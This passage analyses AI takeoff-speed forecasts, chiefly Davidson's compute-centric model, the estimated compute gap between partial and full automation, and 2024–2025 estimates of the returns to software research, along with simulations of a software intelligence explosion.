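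Yudkowsky's main scenario fits the model less well. The model assumes that 2020 algorithms would be good enough with sufficient compute, and that better algorithms only reduce the compute needed. It therefore can't represent a new kind of AI that makes compute targets irrelevant. Davidson handles this possibility outside the model, assigning a probability of about 6% to a jump somewhere around the human range worth more than ten years of earlier progress.

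### Objections and replies

Critics pointed out that the model moves people to new work the moment AI takes over their old tasks. Davidson agrees that delays in reassigning people would slow takeoff, but he expects them to matter more in the wider economy than in AI research. AI might replace every truck driver, but he doesn't expect it to take over one whole job in AI research and leave the others untouched. Most of the acceleration comes from research, so he thinks modeling the delays better would change the result only a little. He still made his own estimates about 30% longer than the model's, partly because of these delays.

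AI's use in the wider economy could lag far behind its capabilities. Davidson guesses in a companion post that, if AI is safe to use, the share of tasks it automates in practice would take about ten years to rise from 20% to over 95%, while the share it is able to automate would take about three. He also gives a 15% chance that AI adds less than $3 trillion a year to the economy before it could disempower humanity.

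Davidson calls the model's treatment of investment a significant weakness, because it doesn't represent companies' reasons for spending money, only a jump in growth rates at wake-up. In *Comments from Ryan*, Greenblatt credits GATE, a later model, with a better account of how companies earn money from automation and invest it in chip factories.

In *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds (2023)*, Trent Kannegieter raised five objections, each a reason to expect full automation later. He argued that training data could get worse as AI-generated text fills the internet, that language models lack abstract reasoning, that automation would raise GDP less than Davidson assumed, that adding researchers helps less than the model implies, and that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would set chip-making back by about 20 months. Davidson welcomed the review, and in their exchange Kannegieter accepted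 that the share of GDP going into AI can rise even if GDP doesn't, and that new talent can partly offset duplicated work.

The argument about reasoning has become less convincing since language models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The argument about data concerns a real omission, because Davidson's model has no input for data. He says takeoff could be slower or faster depending on how quickly developers can get more data.

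Kannegieter also found that lowering λ from 0.7 to 0.1 delays full automation from 2040 to 2045. A commenter replied that using a tool to make every researcher twice as fast is different from hiring twice as many researchers, so λ shouldn't apply. This seems right, so the model may understate the gains from AI assistants.

Another problem is in the code. It derives the thresholds for the easiest tasks from the requirement for the hardest ones. Suppose someone decides that full automation needs 10^39 operations instead of 10^36, but that 20% of tasks still needs 10^32. The gap then grows from 10,000 to ten million, and all the thresholds except the one for 20% change:

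| Share of tasks AI can do | Full automation at 10^36 | Full automation at 10^39 |
|---|---|---|
| First tasks | 10^30 | 3 × 10^28 |
| 5% | 4 × 10^30 | 3 × 10^29 |
| 20% | 10^32 | 10^32 |
| 50% | 5 × 10^33 | 10^35 |
| 100% | 10^36 | 10^39 |

In the model, making the hardest tasks harder also makes the easiest tasks easier, which brings wake-up forward by about two and a half years. There is no good reason to expect this in reality. The extra AI labour and investment then speed up later progress, so the error also affects when AI can do harder tasks.

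Davidson calls his central estimates of investment growth "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". Alexander suspected that forecasters with many uncertain inputs adjust them until the answer looks sensible, and he noticed that the median date for full automation, 2043, matched the prevailing opinion in early 2023. He was less suspicious of the three-year takeoff because there was no prevailing opinion about it. In the interactive version, he could easily move the date but had trouble removing the burst of progress at the end. Setting λ very low removed it, as did setting every input to its "conservative" value.

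The burst is therefore fairly robust to the inputs, but this is little evidence that the model has the right structure, because every run relies on the assumptions that compute leads smoothly to capability and that capability leads promptly to research.

### The 2023 forecast in late 2026

In early 2023, Davidson's main analysis gave a median date of 2043 for full automation and a 10% chance that it would happen before 2030. Events through late 2026 therefore could not refute the whole distribution, but the growth rates behind it are easier to check.

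The table compares the rates Davidson expected just after wake-up with those implied by Alexander's 2026 retrospective on Cotra's report. Each figure is a multiple per year.

| Quantity | Davidson, just after wake-up | Actual growth since Cotra's report |
|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency | 1.4 | about 3 |
| Physical compute in the largest training run | 3.3 | about 3.6 |
| Effective compute | 4.5 | 10.7 |

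Physical compute grew about as fast as Davidson expected it to grow after wake-up, which Alexander says the model placed around 2034. Alexander already thought in 2023 that this date was much too late. Davidson had also expected spending on the largest training run to rise 400-fold between 2022 and 2030, before wake-up, so his investment assumptions were not far off.

The larger error was about software progress. Davidson had called his assumption conservative and wrote that a more aggressive one would bring full automation forward by two to five years and speed up takeoff. Software actually improved faster than the one-to-two-year doublings he had considered but not used. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, it crosses a 10,000-fold gap in just under four years without help from AI, compared with eight years in his simple calculation. That pace may not last, because the share of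 the world's chips in one training run can't keep rising and some of the measured software gains depend on larger runs. But the faster growth explains why the predicted date moved to 2030 when Crox entered newer growth rates in 2025.

The automation thresholds also look doubtful. Training GPT-3 took about 10^23 operations in 2020, and growth of 10.7-fold a year for six and a half years gives roughly 10^30 by the end of 2026. With Davidson's best-guess inputs, AI first becomes able to automate tasks at about that level. Yet programmers were already using tools such as Codex and Copilot for parts of their work when the report came out.

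One explanation is that full automation needs far less than 10^36 operations, which would also make takeoff faster. Another is that the easiest tasks are much easier than they are in the code. Davidson thought that getting from 1% to 20% of tasks would take an increase in effective compute about as large as getting from 20% to 100%, or larger, but in the code it is less than half as large on a logarithmic scale. If only the lower thresholds are wrong, wake-up and the first help with research come earlier, while the distance from 20% to full automation stays the same.

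## How much more compute full automation needs than partial automation

Davidson estimated that AI needs 10,000 times more effective compute to do all cognitive tasks than to do a fifth of them. People who expected a fast takeoff had for years addressed a similar question less exactly, arguing that human minds are all very much alike, so an AI that could match a dull person would soon match a genius.

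### From the village idiot to Einstein

Yudkowsky made this argument in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), a post he published six months before the debate with Hanson. His diagram of intelligence puts the "village idiot" and Einstein close together, with a mouse and a chimpanzee to their left and a long stretch of possible minds to their right. In everyday life, he wrote, the two seem to be at opposite ends of the scale. He put them close together because both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and Einstein has at most some minor genetic adjustments. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and told Yudkowsky that Einstein should be far off to the right.

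*Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Scott Alexander, Slate Star Codex, 2017) explains what the diagram implies for forecasts. If AI reaches the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030, people tend to expect it to reach the level of an average person in 2040 and Einstein in 2050. On Yudkowsky's scale, AI might match the average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein on 2 January. The width of the human range therefore matters for safety. According to *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?*, a discussion question for effective altruists, it determines the time between economically important AI and dangerous AI.

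Anatomy is a poor measure of this width. A commenter on Overcoming Bias' *Did Hofstadter explain the remark?* pointed out that mice also have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so by the same standard a mouse is close to Einstein. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* adds that runners have nearly identical bodies, yet the fastest run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones. Harmful mutations could produce large differences between people, just as breaking a random part makes a machine worse, but the damage would tell us very little about how hard it is to improve the machine.

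### Decades from beginner to champion

The history of AI also provides more direct evidence. Chess programs took about forty years to improve from an Elo rating of 1300 to the world champion's 2800. English draughts programs took over thirty years to go from beginner to superhuman play, according to AI Impacts (2020).

If the human range is narrow, AI should take a long time to reach it and then cross it quickly. The table compares the two periods for three other skills: playing Go, playing the strategy video game StarCraft, and classifying images. The figures come from Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) and from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) and *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* (2020).

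| Skill | Time to reach a beginner | Time from there to the top of the human range |
|---|---|---|
| Go | under 19 years | over 30 years |
| StarCraft | about 0 years | about 21 years, to high professional level |
| Classifying images | over 14 years | 3 years, to the level of a trained person |

Only image classification fits Yudkowsky's picture. Alexander had found Yudkowsky's argument very convincing until he saw Grace's data on games, and he looked for ways to reconcile the two. Perhaps people have to play chess with brain circuits that evolved for something else, and the worst players are about as bad as possible. A chess program would then have almost no distance to cover before reaching the human range. This would also explain why image classification is the exception in the table, since mice can see but can't play Go. Alexander doubted this explanation because of self-driving cars.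 Driving relies on abilities that evolution gave us, yet in 2017 the cars seemed to have been stuck for a while between the worst human drivers and the best.

He also suggested that a self-driving car might have superhuman reflexes but drive very badly on icy roads, so that its performance looks human only on average. He found it surprising that such averages would fall in the human range so often, but the idea is important for what Davidson did next.

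### From years to orders of magnitude

Davidson's gap between partial and full automation is measured in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of effective compute. Years would be an awkward unit because the time AI takes to get from one to the other also depends on how fast its developers are adding resources.

In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson puts an intermediate amateur Go player about 2,800 Elo points below the best player in the world. Each doubling of AlphaGo's training compute added 300 to 700 points, so closing that gap takes four to nine doublings, or one to three orders of magnitude more compute. If compute grows tenfold a year, that would happen in one to three years. Go programmers took more than thirty years, but for most of that time they had no algorithm that improved so steadily with more compute.

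Davidson's effective-compute gap also changed the question by comparing tasks, whereas Yudkowsky's diagram compares people. Suppose that AI needs only ten times more compute to go from the worst human performance to the best on any single task, but that it enters the human range at 10^26 operations for the easiest task and 10^35 for the hardest. If compute grows tenfold a year, AI crosses the human range in each task within a year but takes ten years to get through all of them. Yudkowsky could therefore be right that the gap between the least capable people and Einstein is small, and still be wrong about the length of takeoff.

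### What Davidson based the gap on

Davidson began by setting an upper limit on the compute gap between partial and full automation. The largest training run he knew of in 2022 had used about 3 × 10^24 operations. If full automation takes 10^36, the gap can be at most about 11.5 orders of magnitude. He also doubted that AI trained with 300 times more compute than that run could do 20% of tasks, which lowers the limit to about nine.

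Davidson concluded from studies of brain volume and IQ that a 10% larger brain might add about 4.5 IQ points. A tenfold increase in size takes 24 such steps and would add about 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to 155. He thought this would roughly take someone from being able to do under 20% of tasks to being able to do nearly all of them. Under the Chinchilla recipe, an AI model ten times larger also trains on ten times more data, so its training takes a hundred times more compute, or two orders of magnitude. If the larger model could manage with the same amount of data, as a person with a larger brain has to, the compute gap would be one order of magnitude.

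Davidson himself calls this "extrapolating heroically", and small changes to the inputs matter. Yudkowsky noted in 2013 that brain size correlates with general ability at only about 0.3, and that childhood nutrition and other factors may account for part of the correlation. If these factors account for half the effect Davidson assumed, the brain has to become about a hundred times larger to gain 110 points, and the gap grows from two orders of magnitude to four.

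One way to estimate the compute gap between partial and full automation is to compare brain sizes across species. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and Davidson allowed another factor of three for better "software". If chimpanzees can do just under 20% of cognitive tasks, this implies a gap of one to two orders of magnitude. He also considered rats, whose brains are about a hundred times smaller than ours. He did not think it crazy that rats could do 20% of cognitive tasks if evolution had selected them for it, which would make the gap four to six orders of magnitude. He found the chimpanzee comparison more plausible. Neither comparison is easy to check, because neither animal evolved under selection for the tasks being automated.

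GPT-3 used about 2.5 orders of magnitude more effective compute than GPT-2. From using both models, Davidson had a rough sense that two more jumps of that size would take AI from 20% of language tasks to all of them. That implies a gap of five orders of magnitude, or about four with the more efficient Chinchilla recipe. He raised the estimate back to five because language tasks are only part of cognitive work.

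To estimate how widely tasks vary in difficulty, Davidson started with the researcher Lukas Finnveden's extrapolation of GPT models' scores on a set of language benchmarks. In Finnveden's projections, the models pass 90% on the first benchmark with four to five orders of magnitude less compute than on the last. Davidson reduced this to three orders of magnitude, partly because one of the benchmarks closely resembled the models' training. He then used his judgment to add two more, for a total of five, because people who design benchmarks choose questions that are neither trivial nor hopeless for current AI, whereas real jobs vary much more.

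Differences in how AI learns could widen the spread further. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, was about the same size as GPT-1 but took about 20,000 times more compute to train. If AI can learn easy tasks from ten-second examples but needs month-long examples for the hardest, the difference in example length alone accounts for about five orders of magnitude.

The last consideration, the difficulty of automating part of a job, makes the gap smaller. Davidson imagines 100 basic tasks, with every job requiring 90 of them. An employer can't use AI for part of a job until AI can do 80 of the 90, because splitting the work between people and machines is too much trouble. If AI learns the basic tasks in random order, it becomes useful in nearly all jobs at about the same time, shortly before it can fully automate them.

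The table gives Davidson's best guesses and the weight, from 1 to 5, that he put on each consideration.

| Evidence | Gap in orders of magnitude | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that need long examples | more than 5 | 2 |
| Spread of difficulty between tasks | 5 | 4 |
| Gains from scale within one kind of task | 5 | 3 |
| Brain size across species | 3 | 2 |
| Brain size among people | 2 to 3 | 3 |
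| Difficulty of automating part of a job | smaller than otherwise | 4 |

Davidson's central estimate of the gap was four orders of magnitude, though he wouldn't have been surprised by one or eight. He doesn't describe a formula, but the weighted average of the numerical rows is 4.2 if we take the first row as 5 and the fifth as 2.5. His estimate is higher if full automation needs more compute. He expects a gap of two to three orders of magnitude if it needs only 10^30 operations, and five to six if it needs 10^38 or more.

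In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander calls these considerations "hand-wavy", which is fair because most of the numbers come from intuitions about what a chimpanzee, a person with an IQ of 45 or a larger GPT could do at work.

### How long the crossing takes

In orders of magnitude, Davidson's formula for the crossing time becomes a simple division:

years to cross = orders of magnitude in the gap ÷ orders of magnitude gained per year

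If full automation needs 10,000 times as much compute as partial automation, the transition takes four years when compute grows tenfold a year and two years when it grows a hundredfold a year. If full automation needs only ten times as much, the transition takes one year at tenfold annual growth.

| Growth of effective compute per year | 10-fold gap | 10,000-fold gap | 100-million-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
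| 2.3-fold | 2.8 years | 11 years | 22 years |
| 5-fold | 1.4 years | 5.7 years | 11 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 4 years | 8 years |
| 100-fold | 6 months | 2 years | 4 years |

The first row shows the growth that Cotra's projections imply for the first years after 2020. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson expects that growth during takeoff will probably be more than fivefold a year and could be a hundredfold. He guesses that by the time AI can do 20% of tasks in the economy, it will have made AI research 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast.

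Growth would also speed up along the way, so dividing the gap by a constant growth rate overestimates the time needed. If effective compute grows tenfold a year over the first hundredfold of a 10,000-fold gap and a hundredfold a year over the rest, crossing the gap takes three years instead of four.

The time needed to cross the gap depends more on the size of the gap than on the growth rate. It changes by a factor of eight across Davidson's range for the gap, but by a factor of less than three when growth varies from fivefold to hundredfold.

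The same arithmetic can test the older argument that AI could go from an average person to Einstein in one day. If compute grows tenfold a year, Einstein's abilities would have to require only 0.6% more compute than an average person's. At hundredfold growth, the figure is 1.3%. None of Davidson's evidence suggests a gap that small. Someone who still expects the jump to take a day has to argue that growth will be vastly faster by then, or that a new kind of AI will make compute a bad measure. The arithmetic can also express ordinary disagreements in years. At tenfold growth, Kokotajlo's preferred gap of 100 would take two years less to cross than Davidson's 10,000.

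### One scale for every task

This clarity depends on assuming that a single number, effective compute, determines which tasks an AI can do. Davidson illustrates the gap with Hans Moravec's picture of water slowly rising over a landscape of human abilities, covering low ground such as arithmetic first and the peaks last. In Davidson's version, the area of each piece of land represents the economic value of a task. The picture works only if each task becomes automatable at a fixed level of effective compute.

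The philosophy paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) questions the habit of ranking all intelligences on a single linear scale with humans as the benchmark. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion often rely on such a ranking, because intelligence can't grow exponentially unless its levels can be ordered.

The record of AI since 2025 is strong evidence against ranking AI by human standards. The models that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad could not do all of an ordinary office job. Someone who placed AI on Yudkowsky's diagram by its mathematical ability would have put it near Einstein and expected it to do the office job easily.

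This does not refute Davidson's scale, which orders tasks by the compute AI needs, so olympiad problems can come before office work. In 2023, he had also listed features that would make a task easier for AI than for people, such as plentiful training data, answers that are easier to check than to find, and mistakes that do little harm. Competition mathematics has most of these features. He compared the situation to farming, where we may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks that people did in 1700 with methods that come nowhere near automating the rest.

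The uneven profile weakens some of his evidence. Davidson noted that the brain-size comparisons, which produced the smallest estimates, treat intelligence as one-dimensional. A pocket calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which a person with an IQ of 45 can't do. Without the two rows on brain size, the weighted average of his guesses rises from 4.2 to 5 orders of magnitude, which adds about ten months to the time needed to cross the gap at tenfold growth per year. The difficulty of automating part of a job is still a reason to expect a smaller gap, so a central estimate of four remains defensible, but gaps of one or two orders of magnitude now look less likely.

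A more serious problem is that the order in which AI automates tasks depends on how developers use their compute. AlphaStar and GPT-3 took similar amounts of compute to train, about 2 × 10^23 and 3 × 10^23 operations, yet one plays StarCraft and the other writes text. Software efficiency also differs between tasks. Suppose a new training method helps as much as a hundredfold increase in compute on problems whose answers a computer can check, but doesn't help on any others. If the first 20% of tasks are all checkable, AI can do them with a hundredth of the compute, while full automation needs as much as before. The gap widens from a factor of 10,000 to a factor of a million. If compute grows tenfold a year, takeoff then lasts six years instead of four, only because it starts earlier.

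The compute estimate for full automation is even more sensitive, since a single task that is hard to automate is enough to delay it. Some models from 2026 therefore leave out full automation and estimate how fast research could go if AI never did all of it.

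## Estimates of the returns to software research, 2024–2025

If AI does all AI research while the stock of chips stays fixed, software progress accelerates only when r, the returns to software research, is above 1. Davidson's 2023 model set r at 1.25, on weak evidence. In 2024 and 2025, several groups tried to estimate r more carefully, using methods economists had developed for other technologies.

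*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared research effort with its results across industries, products and firms. In every case, effort was rising and each researcher was achieving less. An explosion is still possible, because r can be above 1 while ideas get harder to find. The value of r is about 5 for computer chips and about 0.32 for the US economy as a whole, and AI software could resemble either one.

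### Dividing one growth rate by another

The usual shortcut is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency (g_A) by the growth rate of research effort (g_R). When efficiency grows at a steady rate, the research equation implies that the growing effort exactly offsets the growing difficulty of new ideas, so

λ · g_R = β · g_A, and therefore r = λ/β = g_A ÷ g_R

Between 1948 and 2014, US productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15%. The ratio of these growth rates is 0.27, close to the figure from Bloom and his co-authors.

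The shortcut is exact only if both quantities have been growing exponentially for long enough to settle into a steady state. If a fixed number of people work on a young technology and keep finding easy improvements, effort isn't growing, so the shortcut gives an infinite r, whatever the true value is. Erdil and colleagues show that the shortcut works reasonably well outside the steady state if effort keeps rising and λ is large, but it can mislead badly when λ is small.

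Even when the shortcut works, it gives only the ratio of λ to β. US productivity and the number of researchers are so closely correlated (0.974) that 67 years of data contain about as much information on λ and β separately as three independent observations would. Someone could therefore know r precisely and still not know how sharply growth would accelerate.

### Chess and four thinner data sets

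The best data on software come from Stockfish, a leading open-source chess program. Its developers test proposed changes on a shared platform that logs every test. Erdil and his co-authors measured research effort by the number of tests per day, and progress by 255 measurements of the program's strength between 2013 and 2024. They converted Elo points into efficiency using the known gain from running Stockfish on a faster computer, which makes about 99 points equivalent to a doubling of efficiency.

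Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so the shortcut gives an r of 2.4. But there was enough data to fit the whole equation, with an allowance for sudden jumps such as the one in 2020, when Stockfish began to use a neural network. This fit gave a λ of 0.39, a β of 0.48 and an r of 0.83. At that r, 23% annual growth in testing can sustain only about 19% annual growth in efficiency in the long run, which implies that most of the 55% was temporary. The standard error of r is 0.15, so the threshold of 1 is little more than one standard error away.

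For computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and two older fields, they had only one average growth rate of efficiency per field. They measured effort by counting the people who wrote relevant papers listed in OpenAlex, a database of publications. For each field, they started from a very broad prior for r, with a median of 1 and a 90% range from 0.03 to 37, and updated it on the growth rate. All four medians were above 1, ranging from 1.08 for linear programming, a standard optimization method, to 3.54 for SAT solvers, which work out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once.

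The SAT figure is weaker than it looks because its two-year doubling time is an assumption, based on the two-year doubling of Moore's law and a statement in another paper's abstract that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

The estimates for these fields are also fairly close to the shortcut's. For computer vision, the median is 1.44 and the shortcut gives 1.45. The two are close largely because, under the prior, steady exponential growth is the typical case. If computer vision were like chess, where better data cut the shortcut's answer by two thirds, its r would be about 0.5. Checking this would require a finer record of progress in computer vision.

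Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives chess the most weight for this reason, and calls the result weak evidence against an explosion. But a chess engine is not much like a language model, and Stockfish's tests are experiments, so their number may track available computers more closely than researchers' work. The data from the other fields don't measure how many AI researchers a chip can run, because the vision data concern the computation needed for training and the reinforcement-learning data concern how much practice a program needs.

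### Adjusting the estimate for AI research

In 2025 Daniel Eth and Davidson argued that a software intelligence explosion was plausible, with r somewhere between about 1 and 4. Davidson and Houlden estimated a median of 1.2 in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They started with an estimate from computer vision, which they considered the best data on the question, although the people who had produced that estimate trusted the chess data more. They then made five adjustments to it.

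| Step | r |
|---|---|
| Estimate from computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training makes AI smarter as well as cheaper | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and similar methods add further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer try algorithms at new, larger scales | 1.7 |
| Easy improvements run out before AI takes over the research | 1.2 |

For the second row, they count a software improvement as one doubling if it is worth as much as running twice as many copies of the AI. Small machine-learning experiments suggested that doubling training efficiency is worth about 1.7 such doublings, while studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. They chose 2. The final r would be 1.0 with 1.7 and 1.5 with 2.5, so whether r clears the threshold depends on which of these two loosely relevant kinds of evidence they use.

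The correction for scale multiplies r by 9/16, a ratio taken from two studies of image recognition. One found that efficiency doubled every 9 months. The other, from OpenAI, measured efficiency only at a fixed level of performance and found a doubling time of 16 months. Doubling times for language models, 7 months at growing scale and 13 months at fixed scale, give almost the same factor.

An appendix estimates r from gains in how efficiently AI runs, leaving out gains in intelligence. It puts r between 1 and 2, which Forethought takes as a sign that an r above 1 is fairly likely even without smarter AI. However, the appendix doesn't apply the last three corrections in the table, which together cut r by about 70% and would lower this estimate to between 0.3 and 0.6. The case for an r above 1 therefore depends heavily on AI researchers becoming smarter, not just more numerous.

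### Estimates for language models

In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill estimated r for language models directly. When they measured research effort by the number of published papers, their central estimate was 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for computer vision.

They also tried measuring effort inside one company, OpenAI, from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 onwards. Spending on compute grew at a continuous rate of 1.3 a year (about 3.7-fold) and staff at 0.85 (about 2.3-fold), while the efficiency of language-model training grew at 1.1 (about threefold). To combine staff and compute, they weighted each by its share of research spending. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, which makes compute 59% of the total. A more careful count gave 75%, and they took 67%. This gives

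r = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

In a software intelligence explosion, however, only the number of AI researchers rises, while the compute for their experiments stays the same. If a 1% increase in researchers adds only a third of a percent to research effort, we have to multiply r by a third before comparing it with 1. That turns 1.89 into 0.63, 1.26 into 0.42 and 0.96 into 0.32, all below 1. The calculation assumes that researchers can partly make up for missing compute, and Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, found that whether they can depends on how one models experiments.

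The table gives the estimates before this last correction. The ranges are 90% intervals where the authors calculated them, and the range for chess is derived from that estimate's standard error.

| Study | Field | Measure of research effort | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues | US economy | research spending divided by wages | 0.32 | none given |
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess | tests per day | 0.83 | 0.58 to 1.07 |
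| same | Computer vision | authors | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| same | Reinforcement learning | authors | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| same | SAT solvers | authors | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| same | Linear programming | authors | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Eth and Davidson | AI software | earlier estimates, adjusted | none given | about 1 to 4 |
| Forethought (Davidson and Houlden) | AI software | vision estimate, adjusted | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
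| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | papers | 1.89 | above 1 |
| same | Computer vision | papers | 1.26 | wide |
| same | Language models | OpenAI's staff and compute | 0.96 | none given |

### Why the estimates differ

Some of the spread reflects real differences between fields, but the estimates for AI differ mainly in how they treat compute and intelligence.

Davidson and Houlden cut r by only a quarter to allow for fixed experiment compute, while Ho and Whitfill cut it by two thirds. The smaller cut is hard to reconcile with Davidson and Houlden's own equations, which give researchers and compute equal weight. If experiment compute had grown only as fast as the number of researchers, holding it fixed should halve r, and at OpenAI it grew faster than that. A cut of a quarter amounts to assuming that useful experiment compute grew a third as fast as the research workforce. Davidson and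 Houlden support something like this assumption by arguing that the most important experiments are nearly as large as a leading training run, and because those runs have grown too, companies can't run more such experiments than before.

Davidson and Houlden also double r because better software makes AI researchers smarter, a step that Ho and Whitfill's calculation doesn't include. Doubling their corrected figure for language models brings it from 0.63 back up to 1.26. The two sides could therefore agree on every growth rate in the data and still disagree about whether an explosion follows.

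Estimates of r are proportional to the growth rate of software, which is itself uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put models that had taken different tests on a common scale and found faster growth in efficiency than earlier work, though the results were broadly consistent. If language-model software had improved fourfold a year instead of threefold, the estimate of r from OpenAI's inputs would be 1.2 instead of 0.96.

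### Simulating an explosion

An r above 1 says little about how much progress an explosion would bring, so Davidson and Houlden built a simulation. It starts when a company replaces each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Compute then stays fixed while software goes through one doubling after another, according to the rule

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p · (1/r − 1))

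Here p measures how much faster progress gets when the number of researchers doubles. It is λ multiplied by the weight of labour in research, and its median value is 0.3. The simulation lowers r by the same amount after every doubling, so that r reaches zero when software hits a ceiling. The results depend mainly on the initial speed-up, the distance to the ceiling, and r.

| Input | Low | Median | High |
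|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Orders of magnitude to the ceiling | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The estimate of the initial speed-up comes partly from theory. If labour and compute have equal weight, making every researcher think 30 times as fast speeds up progress by a factor of 30^0.5, or 5.5. Having 30 times as many researchers speeds it up by a further factor of only 2.8, because they partly duplicate each other's work. Multiplied together, these give a factor of about 15. Five AI researchers' survey answers implied a factor of 10 when they were asked about the total effect and 28 when they were asked about each source of improvement separately. Davidson and Houlden chose 8, below all three estimates, because weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements.

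They estimated the distance to the ceiling by comparing AI with human learning. They assumed that training the first AI able to do all the research takes 10^28 operations, and that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24. That leaves roughly four orders of magnitude before AI learns as efficiently as people do, and they allowed for a range of two to six.

They then listed ways to do better than the brain. The Chinchilla recipe implies that a brain with 10^14 synapses should learn from far more than the roughly one billion seconds of experience a person gets, and fixing this could improve on the brain by a factor of 10 to 100,000. Better teaching material might contribute a factor of 3 to 300, escaping the brain's physical constraints 3 to 100, and a fundamentally better learning algorithm 3 to 30. With a few smaller items, the total is between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. They capped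 it at 10 because the upper end looked extreme and some items may overlap.

At the median values, software initially doubles every 11 days, compared with every three months before automation, and each doubling takes about 97% as long as the last. Progress starts to slow when r falls below 1, a sixth of the way to the ceiling, and by then it is only about 30% faster than at the start. An r of 1.2 therefore technically produces an explosion, but a reader could easily miss the acceleration on a graph.

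The simulation still gives a 57% chance that more than three years of AI progress will happen within one year, and an 18% chance of more than ten. Davidson and Houlden round these to 60% and 20%. A year of progress here means about a tenfold increase in effective compute, which is what AI developers recently achieved in a year from better software and more compute together. Davidson and Houlden assume that software contributed half of this, so with compute fixed, software would have to improve six times as fast as before to produce three years of progress in one year.

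This helps to explain the 60%. Given the range they chose, the initial speed-up alone has a 60% chance of being above six, so the answer would be nearly the same if progress simply stayed at that pace. The value of r matters more for shorter and more extreme bursts. Three years of progress in four months requires software to improve 18 times as fast. The initial speed-up exceeds 18 in only 21% of cases, but the chance of such a burst in the simulation is 41%.

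Davidson and Houlden also tried a version in which developers have to use some of the gains to shorten their training runs, and the results hardly changed. In another version, AI speeds up research gradually over five years before full automation. This raises the chance of ten years' progress in one year to 32%, mostly because this version starts earlier, with a higher r and more room for improvement.

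### Crude inputs in an elaborate model

Some readers complained that the paper's equations, distributions and thousands of simulated futures gave a misleading impression of how much anyone knew. One asked why the range for a better learning algorithm was 3 to 30, and not 300 or 3 million. Known physical limits barely constrain the number, and the paper gave no argument against larger values. Another reader compared the exercise to calculating the area of a square to ten digits after measuring its side to within 10%.

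Davidson answered that the model is four lines of code and that the paper is long because it estimates each input in several ways. He agreed that the range for the learning algorithm was especially poorly grounded. He had asked people with relevant expertise to guess, and he accepted that the uncertainty about the ceiling should be much wider. But he thought dropping the mathematics would have made the forecast worse, since readers can change an explicit assumption and see how the forecast changes. He also removed the word "exactly" from a sentence about how dramatic the explosion would be.

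He then ran such a test himself, raising the upper limit on improvement beyond human learning from 10 orders of magnitude to 16. The chance of making three years' progress in one year barely changed, while the chance of making ten years' progress in one year rose by about ten percentage points. The complaint therefore applies most strongly to the forecasts of extreme outcomes. The three-year result has a different weakness. It depends on the initial speed-up, and much of the evidence for that is a few researchers' guesses about a hypothetical laboratory.

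### The case for experiments

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have already learned most of what they can about r from the existing data. A count of language-model papers misses ideas from other fields. Transformers, for example, use "residual connections", which let information skip layers of a network, an idea that owes much to work on computer vision. Measuring research effort by OpenAI's own staff and compute likewise leaves out the academic research the company draws on. Academic resources have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would lower the measured growth of research effort and raise the estimate of r.

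The records of progress are also poor. For language models they give only an average growth rate, so Ho and Whitfill had to assume that software improved at a constant pace. They consider the evidence for this weak, and suspect that progress may have accelerated with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

They also doubt that the research equation applies to an explosion. Economists developed it for inputs that grow by a few percent a year, whereas the number of AI researchers could grow by orders of magnitude within a few years. The equation sets no limit on how much work can happen in parallel, so it implies that a large enough workforce could make any amount of progress in five minutes. But researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed an alternative in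 which the current quality of software limits how much progress can come from adding researchers, but its parameters are even harder to estimate.

The equation also omits data quality. If better training data accounts for most of what people call software progress, past growth may be a poor guide to what AI researchers could achieve by inventing algorithms. Ho and Whitfill would then think an explosion less likely, though they add that AI might also improve the data by filtering it or creating more varied training problems.

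They propose controlled experiments to measure how much of the progress comes from data and how much from algorithms. Past studies compared published models, which usually differed in both. An experimenter could instead train old and new algorithms on the same data, then train one algorithm on old and new data.

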